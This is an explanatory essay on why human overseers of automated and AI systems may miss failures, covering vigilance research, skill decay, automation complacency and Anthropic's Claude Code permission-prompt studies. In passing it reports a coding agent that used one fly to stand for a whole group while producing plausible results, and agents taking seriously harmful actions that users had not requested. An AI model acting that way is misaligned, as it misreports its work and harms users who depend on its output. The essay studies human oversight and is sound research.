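During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The observers were well trained and had good reason to concentrate, but they missed more signals the longer they watched. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his "Clock Test" (1948), people watched a pointer move in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

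Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments it was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, adds that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

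A break restores attention, so the vigilance decrement can't explain why halt authority would weaken over years. It limits a watcher on any day, including her first. But some effects carry over between sessions. The National Academies chapter cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, regardless of how common signals were in the later test. An operator who joins a plant during a quiet period might therefore stay less watchful afterwards, though the sessions in these experiments weren't years apart.

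Laboratory tasks may also exaggerate the problem, since most are duller than a control room. When people had between 6 and 36 sources to watch, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

### Why people miss what they seldom find

Mackworth's signals disappeared if nobody noticed them at once, but a radiologist or baggage screener can study an image until she is ready to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Even so, people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search pictures somewhat like baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

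The usual explanation is that people start to demand more evidence before they report a problem. Suppose an inspector gives every item a suspicion score and reports those above a cut-off. Sound items average 40 and faulty ones 65, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. Because the curves overlap, any cut-off will produce some mistakes.

| | Cut-off of 50 | Cut-off of 60 |
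|---|---|---|
| Share of faulty items she misses | 7% | 31% |
| Share of sound items she reports | 16% | 2% |
| Mistakes in 1,000 items if 500 are faulty | 113 | 166 |
| Mistakes in 1,000 items if 10 are faulty | 158 | 26 |

Psychologists call the cut-off her criterion and her ability to tell faulty items from sound ones her sensitivity. Her sensitivity is the same in both columns. She makes fewer mistakes with the lower cut-off when half the items are faulty. When only ten are faulty, she makes far fewer with the higher cut-off, although she misses three of the ten instead of fewer than one.

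Raising the cut-off therefore makes sense if all mistakes are equally bad. With ten faulty items, it spares her about 135 false alarms but adds 2.4 misses, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 56 times as bad as a false alarm. Halt authority exists for dangers where a miss can be much worse than that.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, the amount of evidence they needed before reporting a target, rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. Their sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The average may be too high, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests publication bias, and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data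 needed to include them. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt.

The shift was larger when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. An operator who lets a warning sign pass and sees the plant run normally gets similar feedback, but only for dangers that don't develop.

A raised criterion makes it harder to tell lost willingness from lost practice. The National Academies chapter explains that the criterion depends on what people expect to see and on what they think will happen to them if they are right or wrong. An inspector may raise her criterion because faults are rare or because her manager resents false alarms, and both produce the same pattern of mistakes. If an auditor later asked her about a planted fault, she might truthfully say that she had noticed something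 but not enough to report.

### Did they fail to see it?

Some of these misses may be mistakes in responding. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects. Those who could not change their answers missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one and 31% when only 2% did. The others could press a key to correct their previous answer, and they missed only 4% and 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people had often seen the tool but pressed "absent" too quickly, out of habit.

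If so, a reviewer could avoid many misses by having a few seconds to take back an approval. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) soon replied that people frequently miss some types of rare targets even when they can correct their responses.

Another possibility is that people's minds drift when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. This finding relies on people's own reports, and the targets appeared in 10% of trials, which is more often than most industrial dangers occur.

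Mind wandering and a raised criterion are also hard to tell apart. According to the review of vigilance research, someone who stops attending for a while makes fewer correct reports and fewer false ones, which looks partly like a raised criterion. The remedies may differ, though. A rest could restore attention, but it would not change a radiologist's well-founded belief that the next scan is probably healthy.

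### The same cancers, found and missed

The best evidence from real work comes from breast-cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the normal workload of a hospital's 14 specialist radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising a planted case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing it was a study.

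The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the study session. Fifteen cancers had gone unnoticed in the clinic, and all six readers found seven of those in the study session. The radiologists had between 5 and 30 years' experience in breast imaging, and they had evidently not lost the ability to see these tumours.

The laboratory and the clinic differed in more than how common cancer was. Reporting a healthy scan as suspicious had no consequences in the laboratory, but in the clinic it would call a worried woman back for tests. That alone might make radiologists report more freely in the laboratory. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20%, compared with 27% in the laboratory), as we would expect if radiologists needed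 stronger evidence there before reporting a scan as suspicious, but this difference could be due to chance.

Not every experiment finds that people miss rare targets more often. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports that even beginners were no more likely to miss rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a large effect in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may exist because players who had hardly ever seen an item didn't know what it looked like.

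This can happen without years of disuse. Fleck and Mitroff's experiment lasted about 80 minutes, and the effect appeared whether people began with common targets or rare ones. A new overseer of a very safe plant might therefore miss nearly as much as one who had watched it for a decade. An auditor who found that both did badly would be wrong to conclude that the experienced overseer's ability had decayed.

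### When a machine checks first

Overseers increasingly supervise a machine that does the monitoring. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a flight simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system looked for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions, either 14 in 16 or 9 in 16. For others, it switched between the two rates every ten minutes.

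After about 20 minutes, participants using a system with constant reliability caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those using a system with varying reliability caught about four-fifths. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency and described their results as the first experimental evidence of how it affects performance.

The better constant system caught 87.5% of malfunctions, and a person who catches a third of the rest brings the total to about 92%. The changeable system caught only 72% on average, but a person who catches four-fifths of the rest brings the total to about 94%. If these averages held for each group, people and the changeable system together caught slightly more malfunctions.

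When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They could evidently recognise the failures, but they checked for them less often when they had other work to do. They resemble the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has less reason to investigate when her subordinate is usually right.

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to calling people complacent just because they miss a failure in a reliable system. Someone who checks such a system only as often as its record justifies will still sometimes miss a failure. To show complacency, a researcher would have to establish how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less. The objection is more about blame than safety, because the overseer misses the failure either way.

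In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice doesn't remove it. They argue that people become complacent when their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Expertise doesn't solve this problem, because an operator who knows a plant well still can't look at two displays at once. A veteran may even check the machine less than a beginner does, because she has seen it be right more often.

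These experiments provide little evidence about what happens over years. Each participant in the 1993 study worked for only two hours, so the results show how fast checking can decline but not whether it keeps declining. The system also didn't improve or deteriorate over months, as real ones do. And the participants knew that failures would occur, whereas an operator whose system has worked for ten years may doubt that it will fail.

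### Which skills fade fastest

Of the things an overseer can lose through lack of practice, skill is the one that clearly depends on how long the gap lasts. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. People lost almost no skill within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice, their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training.

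People retained physical skills better than mental ones, and tasks that called for speed better than tasks that called for accuracy. An operator with the authority to halt a system will probably still be able to press the shutdown button after ten years, because that is a simple physical act. But deciding whether a rising temperature justifies pressing it is a mental task that requires accuracy, so she may lose that judgement long before she loses the ability to press the button.

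The average probably overstates the loss for experienced staff. In many experiments on forgetting, researchers teach people a new task and test them later, while a plant operator may have done her job for twenty years before it was automated. People who keep practising a skill after mastering it usually retain it longer.

Airline pilots are a good test because they are highly experienced and the autopilot does much of their flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even when they said they rarely practised.

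The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that hand-flying requires. Without a map display, some lost track of where the aircraft was. Others struggled to decide which navigational step came next or to recognise that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

This fits what Arthur and colleagues found about physical and mental skills, but it doesn't prove that the pilots' skills had declined. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once and had no scores from before the pilot began to rely on automation. Some may always have been poor at navigating without a map. The link with mind wandering could also run the other way, if pilots who understand less of what the automation is doing find it harder to stay interested. Badly flown go-arounds show that even experienced pilots can mishandle a manoeuvre that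 takes them by surprise.

If the link is causal, though, a pilot could practise the mental part of the job without touching the controls, by following the flight in her head and predicting what the autopilot will do next. What she did in the years since she last flew by hand would then matter more than how many years had passed.

### Why better automation could make overseers worse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) drew many of these problems together in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She noted that designers often regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them. But designers can automate only what they can specify in advance, so operators keep the tasks that nobody knew how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

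Those takeovers tend to be hard. Something unusual has probably happened, so the operator needs more skill than the ordinary work required. She also has to know what state the plant is in. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand would arrive early for a shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over suddenly from a machine has no time to do that.

Bainbridge then argued that people keep such abilities only by using them. Without practice, an operator's manual control loses its fine timing, and she finds it harder to recall what she knows about the process. She also needs to see the results of her decisions, because classroom theory alone would not teach her how the plant responds. Automation removes the everyday work that provided this practice, so an experienced operator may have become inexperienced by the time she has to take over.

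Watching the machine would not fill the gap, because vigilance research had already shown that people can't keep their attention on a source for more than about half an hour when little happens. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Bainbridge added that designers install a machine because it does the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it is doing the job well.

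The problem therefore gets worse as the machine improves, because an operator whose machine fails only once in ten years gets almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

The evidence supports some of these steps better than others. Her claim about hand control looks too pessimistic for the airline pilots, who flew well with little practice, but their difficulties with navigation fit her claim about knowledge of the process. The step about lost practice is also weaker than it looks, because operators who ran a plant by hand seldom met a runaway reaction either. Their daily work taught them how the plant normally behaved, which would help them notice a problem, but gave them little practice in handling the worst ones.

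Simulators are the obvious remedy because they let people practise emergencies that are too rare or dangerous to experience at work. An airline pilot can rehearse an engine failure many times without ever having one in flight. Bainbridge recommended simulators but pointed out that an instructor can't simulate a fault nobody has imagined. She therefore thought training should teach general strategies for handling trouble as well as set responses to known faults. Refresher training also costs money, which is hard to justify at a plant where nothing has gone wrong for years.

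Better displays might also help. According to a presentation hosted by NASA, more automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. The presentation's proposal for reducing those problems is to make the automation transparent, so that people can follow what it is doing before they have to take over.

Bainbridge's argument also doesn't show that automation makes a plant more dangerous. Suppose operators without automation face 100 emergencies a year and handle 95% of them, leaving five accidents. If automation cuts the emergencies to ten and the operators, now out of practice, handle only 70%, there are three accidents, so the plant is safer even though its operators are much worse. Automation would have increased the number of accidents only if they handled fewer than half of the ten emergencies. But fewer accidents could still do more harm if the remaining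 emergencies are the largest ones.

Bainbridge's argument applies differently to different generations of operators. She worried that the automated plants of her day depended on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The first operators might lose their ability to judge when to stop the plant, but their successors may never acquire it, so the successors' authority could be nominal from their first day, even if the plant has an excellent record and the rules have not changed.

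## Do people review an AI system's actions less as time goes on?

Plant operators may wait years for a reason to intervene, but programmers who work with AI agents can face hundreds of decisions a day, so any change in how they review the agents' actions should show up much sooner. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission before each action by default. Users could refuse a command, which is an override, or interrupt the agent while it worked, which is closer to a halt.

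### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user prefers another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing, but the 39% makes it unlikely that users approve so many prompts because they are generally reluctant to say no.

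To test whether people read the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was fake, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

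The testers would have added little even as a second check after the automated one. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6%. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands that the check missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

About 17% of testers who saw the planted dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people, and the gap may not reflect a decline in attention. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the command's position at random. If the command appeared after a set time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would include more of the people who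 clicked through quickly, and they might have missed it at the start too.

Even if the decline is real, it happened within a single session. Rest might reverse it, as it did in vigilance experiments, where people watched for rare signals. The decline is also small compared with the failure rate early in a session, when about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command.

The testers were probably less careful than they would be at work, because they were not working on their own projects and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and this may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The study compares how many dangerous commands people and the check caught,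 but not how many safe ones they blocked by mistake.

Evidence from real use suggests the same thing but is hard to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions that used the automated check. However, users chose between the two methods, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

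Many users had also stopped reviewing commands altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that let some commands run without asking. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost any action. A rule that allows every Python command, for instance, lets a Python program delete files or send data elsewhere, though the user may think of it as permission to use one tool. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

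The share of users with a standing rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This is the clearest sign of drift to the status quo over months in either of Anthropic's studies, because once someone writes such a rule, continuing becomes the default. But the figure counts everyone who has written a rule and kept it, so it would tend to rise as users stayed longer, even if each new group behaved just like the last.

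### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

People who stop approving each command may still be supervising the agent in another way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

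Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy in which new users check each action beforehand and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the same figures less weight, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

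The increase in interruptions may not mean that users become more vigilant, because longer turns alone could explain all of it. Suppose a new user's turns last one minute and she interrupts 5% of them. If her turns later last two minutes and she is just as likely to interrupt in any given minute, she will interrupt 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of them. Anthropic did not report interruptions per minute or per action, which would have shown whether longer turns were the cause.

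Most interruptions also had little to do with danger. Anthropic used its own AI to classify 500,000 of them, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but a user who often interrupts to save time could still miss a dangerous command.

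Experienced users may also have differed from beginners from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it was published in February had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent this heavily may have trusted it more to begin with. Anthropic adds that these users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input, and that part of the move away from approvals may come from users changing a default setting they never wanted.

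Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The fall could mean that the staff paid less attention or that the agent made fewer mistakes.

Interrupting, unlike approving, usually happens after the agent has begun to act. This hardly matters for most actions, since a programmer, for example, can usually undo a bad edit ten minutes later. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But at that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions would take about eight irreversible ones, and a user who only watches for trouble may see those too late. Giving up routine approvals could therefore be sensible for reversible work but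 reduce people's control over irreversible actions.

People were also less involved in more complex work. They had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because the AI that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. So human intervention depends partly on the agent identifying when it needs help, much as Aghion and Tirole's superior depends on what her subordinate tells her.

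A better test would plant harmful actions in sessions and compare how many of them experienced users stop in time without manual approval with how many beginners stop by approving each step. If experienced users stopped at least as many, they would have changed their method without losing control. If they stopped fewer, their extra interruptions would not fully make up for the approvals they had given up.

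### Drivers who learn how far they can go

Studies of drivers have an advantage over both Anthropic studies because they follow the same people for weeks. Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system can't handle the situation.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent ten volunteers a Volvo with such a system, called Pilot Assist, for a month. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) first reported that the drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone. IIHS raised this to more than three times after finding errors in how researchers had coded the video. It also said the drivers became 17 times as likely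 to take both hands off the wheel.

The second figure seems to result from mixing up two comparisons. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) reanalysed these drivers along with two more groups. They found that the original ten had both hands off the wheel 0.5% of the time with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, a 12-fold increase. Their 17-fold difference is between the odds of driving hands-free with and without Pilot Assist in the last two weeks.

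The three groups did not all change in the same way. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on distractions such as handling a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or grooming.

| | Group A (10 drivers) | Group B (10 drivers) | Group C (9 drivers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | 5.7% | 7.4% | 31.8% |
| Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | 18.8% | 24.7% | 33.7% |
| Manual driving, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 12.8% | 15.2% |
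| Manual driving, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 9.6% | 18.7% |
| Hours of Pilot Assist analysed, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.0 |
| Hours of Pilot Assist analysed, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 7.9 |

Drivers in groups A and B were more careful with Pilot Assist than without it at first, but less careful by the end. Distraction more than tripled in both groups. But these increases are based on very little driving. Group B's figure for the last two weeks comes from about 36 minutes of video, so a few long meals eaten while driving could account for much of it. Most of the data came from group C, which showed almost no change because its drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the beginning.

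The amount of practice may explain the difference. In the first two weeks, the researchers analysed an average of about ten minutes of Pilot Assist per driver in group A, 14 minutes in group B and two hours in group C. If people relax after their first half-hour with the system, group C's drivers would have done so within days, and a two-week average would hide the change. The published version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), similarly suggests that heavy use on roads where the system works well may bring on distraction sooner.

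Group C differed in other ways too. Its training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the other groups heard more about its limits, and Volvo had updated the software by then. Its drivers may also have been more easily distracted, though they were only slightly more distracted than the others when driving manually. Whatever the cause, some of the drivers who watched the road least had been using the system for only days. An employer who expects vigilance to decline over years might not look for the problem until long after it had appeared.

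Drivers can also learn to satisfy a safeguard without paying more attention. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. Autopilot sensed small turning movements of the wheel to check whether the driver was holding it. If it sensed none, it flashed a message, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and became unavailable for the rest of the trip.

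By the fourth week, drivers triggered the first-stage message 26% more often per mile than in the first week, but they let it escalate 64% less often. They had learned roughly how long they could ignore the road before the warnings became unpleasant. Around the time of a first-stage message, the share of time they spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although one driver accounted for 12 of the month's 16.

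These drivers became more careful in one respect, since they responded faster when the car prompted them. A company that looked only at escalated warnings and lockouts would have concluded that they were becoming more careful overall. But a sensor on the steering wheel triggered those prompts, and it can't detect whether a driver has noticed a lorry stopped ahead. It was also a poor guide to inattention, because in about half of the cases with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel before the first message appeared.

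This makes it harder to tell decay from a change of strategy. The Tesla drivers changed how they supervised the car and became quicker and more efficient at it, but they also watched the road less. A loss of vigilance can therefore take the form of a new strategy. Neither driving study measured whether drivers would have taken over in time if the automation had failed, which is the outcome that matters most, and neither lasted longer than a month.

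### What a supervisor can see

A person watching an agent can step in when something goes wrong only if they can recognize the problem. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory whose staff were testing coding agents on ordinary research tasks. One task compared how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. An agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. It produced a tidy file, and its numbers fell within the range the scientists had set for a correct answer.

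When the scientists checked how the agent reached its answer, they found it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. A reviewer who looked only at the result would have approved it, but the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer with different flies.

The laboratory's lead researcher described another error that would be even harder to notice. Some programming languages number the first frame of a video 0 and others number it 1. An agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, while the program runs normally and the graphs still look right.

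Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing and can control it. Developers often supply a stop button or an approval prompt because these are easier to build than a usable account of the system's work. Without one, Passi and Singh write, oversight "becomes nominal". They mean the user never had what she needed to supervise, which is different from losing it through disuse.

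Giving reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help. Passi and Singh cite an example from another study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. Someone checking one answer might read all of that, but hardly anyone would do it for fifty answers a day.

This offers another explanation for the 97% approval rate. A user may approve a command because she can't tell what it will do and doesn't have ten minutes to find out. This explanation applies less to the planted commands, which were clearly dangerous to anyone who read and understood them.

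The laboratory differs from a typical workplace because its scientists were evaluating agents. Finding mistakes was their job, and they examined most of the work after the agents had finished. Their experience shows how much effort good supervision takes, but not how often other people make that effort. Passi and Singh also argue that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. They did not measure this, and nobody in their account went from careful to careless checking over time.

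### Why better AI makes checking more expensive

Reviewers might check less as AI improves, even if they never became tired, bored or complacent. Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, summarises this argument by two of the school's professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. When an AI system seldom makes mistakes, a reviewer spends nearly all her effort confirming work that was already correct. An employer who rewards her for correct results must therefore offer larger rewards as the AI improves to make checking worth her effort.

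Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set this out mathematically. Let the AI make a mistake with probability *p*, and let *e* be the share of mistakes that the reviewer catches, which depends on how hard she works. Suppose that her effort costs her the equivalent of *e*²/2 dollars per output, and that her employer pays her *R* dollars for each output that is correct in the end. An output is wrong only if the AI makes a mistake and she misses it, so on average she gains

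*R*(1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2.

She does best by choosing *e* = *Rp*. If the employer wants her to catch half of the mistakes, *R* must be 0.5/*p*. For the table, we also assume that each uncaught mistake costs the employer $1,000.

| AI's error rate | Reward needed per correct output | Average pay per output | Loss that her checking prevents per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $50 |
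| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $5 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $0.50 |

The effort costs her only 12.5 cents per output in every row. The reward has to grow because she would collect nearly all of it even if she checked nothing. At an error rate of 10%, the employer gains about $45 per output by paying for her vigilance. At 1%, it would lose about the same amount, so it would do better to stop paying for checks and accept the mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton lists this as one likely response. Organisations may also delay adopting better AI, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

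Paying for accuracy on a random sample of outputs doesn't solve the problem, because the sample contains few mistakes too. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. For more complicated rules, they prove a lower bound on the cost that rises much more slowly than the costs in the table. If the reviewer doesn't mind risk, this bound only triples as the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. The true cost could be higher, but the table's extreme figures are for the simplest kind of payment.

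They also depend on the employer being unable to fine the reviewer. If she earned a fixed wage and lost $500 for each mistake she let through, she would have the same reason to check, and at an error rate of 0.1% the fines would average only 25 cents per output. Few employees would accept such a contract, but the threat of losing a job or a professional licence works somewhat like a fine. A doctor who reviews an AI's diagnoses may also check them because she cares about her patients, a motive the model leaves out.

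Most users of Claude Code have different incentives, since nobody pays them to review commands and any damage is to their own work. Like a superior with a dependable subordinate, they gain less from checking as the agent improves. But they may underestimate its error rate, because they judge it by the mistakes they have noticed, and people who approve commands without reading them notice very few.

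In this model, how much a reviewer checks doesn't depend on how long they have gone without finding a mistake. A newcomer would check as little as a veteran, and both would check more as soon as the AI got worse or the reward went up. But AI systems have been improving quickly, so an employer that tracked its reviewers for several years could see a steady decline in checking that looked just like decay through disuse.

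Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they catch. If one output in 20 contained a planted mistake and the bonus were $10, the reviewer in the example would again choose to catch half of all mistakes, at an average cost of 25 cents per output, however reliable the AI became. This works only if she can't tell planted mistakes from real ones. The same bonus would also be useful in Anthropic's experiment. If testers offered the bonus caught most of the dangerous commands, the other testers could probably recognise the danger but had no reason to look.

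## Do overseers lose the skill to judge what an AI system produces?

A bonus can motivate a reviewer to look harder, but it won't help if she can't recognise a mistake. She may have lost that skill because an AI system has done the work for years. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines this deskilling as the atrophy of a previously held skill through sustained disuse. She may instead have learned the job with AI from the start and never acquired the skill. Or she may still have the skill but not use it, because she trusts the system more than herself or isn't paying attention.

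People often call all three deskilling because she approves bad work in each case. To tell them apart, her employer would need to know how well she judges cases without AI, both now and before she started using it.

| | Without AI, before | Without AI, now | With a faulty AI, now |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lost the skill | Good | Poor | Poor |
| She never acquired it | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| She has it but doesn't use it | Good | Good | Poor |

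### Doctors and a failing AI

An experiment with heart sounds shows the third pattern unusually clearly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The researchers gave them advice from an AI system and told them it was 96% accurate, but had edited the advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

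The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who realised the advice was now always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite. Afterwards, only six of the 48 (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

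Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise it. Their accuracy in telling normal sounds from abnormal ones in these first answers did not significantly decline during the session, but some then gave up correct answers to match wrong advice. Neither fatigue nor lost skill explains that, and a single session is far too short for a skill to fade from disuse.

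There was no sign that committing to an answer first protected physicians from bad advice, although the researchers had expected it to. On the last ten recordings, the physicians who answered first ended up with 52% correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. A gap of this size between two groups of 24 could be due to chance.

The physicians who answered first also became less confident in their own answers, although those answers were no less accurate. A physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on two or three of the first ten recordings, four or five of the second ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last ten. She could tell that either she or the AI was making more mistakes, but because she had heard that the AI was 96% accurate, she might conclude that the mistakes were hers. Schlicker and colleagues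 tentatively suggest a similar explanation.

Overriding an output and halting a system also required different observations. Even at the end, the physicians usually rejected the wrong advice, but few inferred that the system had broken down. To halt a system, an overseer has to notice a pattern across many cases, and she may correct several errors without seeing it.

The physicians in the experiment had no patient to examine and no colleague to ask, which made the malfunction harder to notice. But real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to 0%, and so harder to notice than this one.

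### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021, switching it on for some days and off for others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

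The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors certainly had a skill to lose, since they averaged almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

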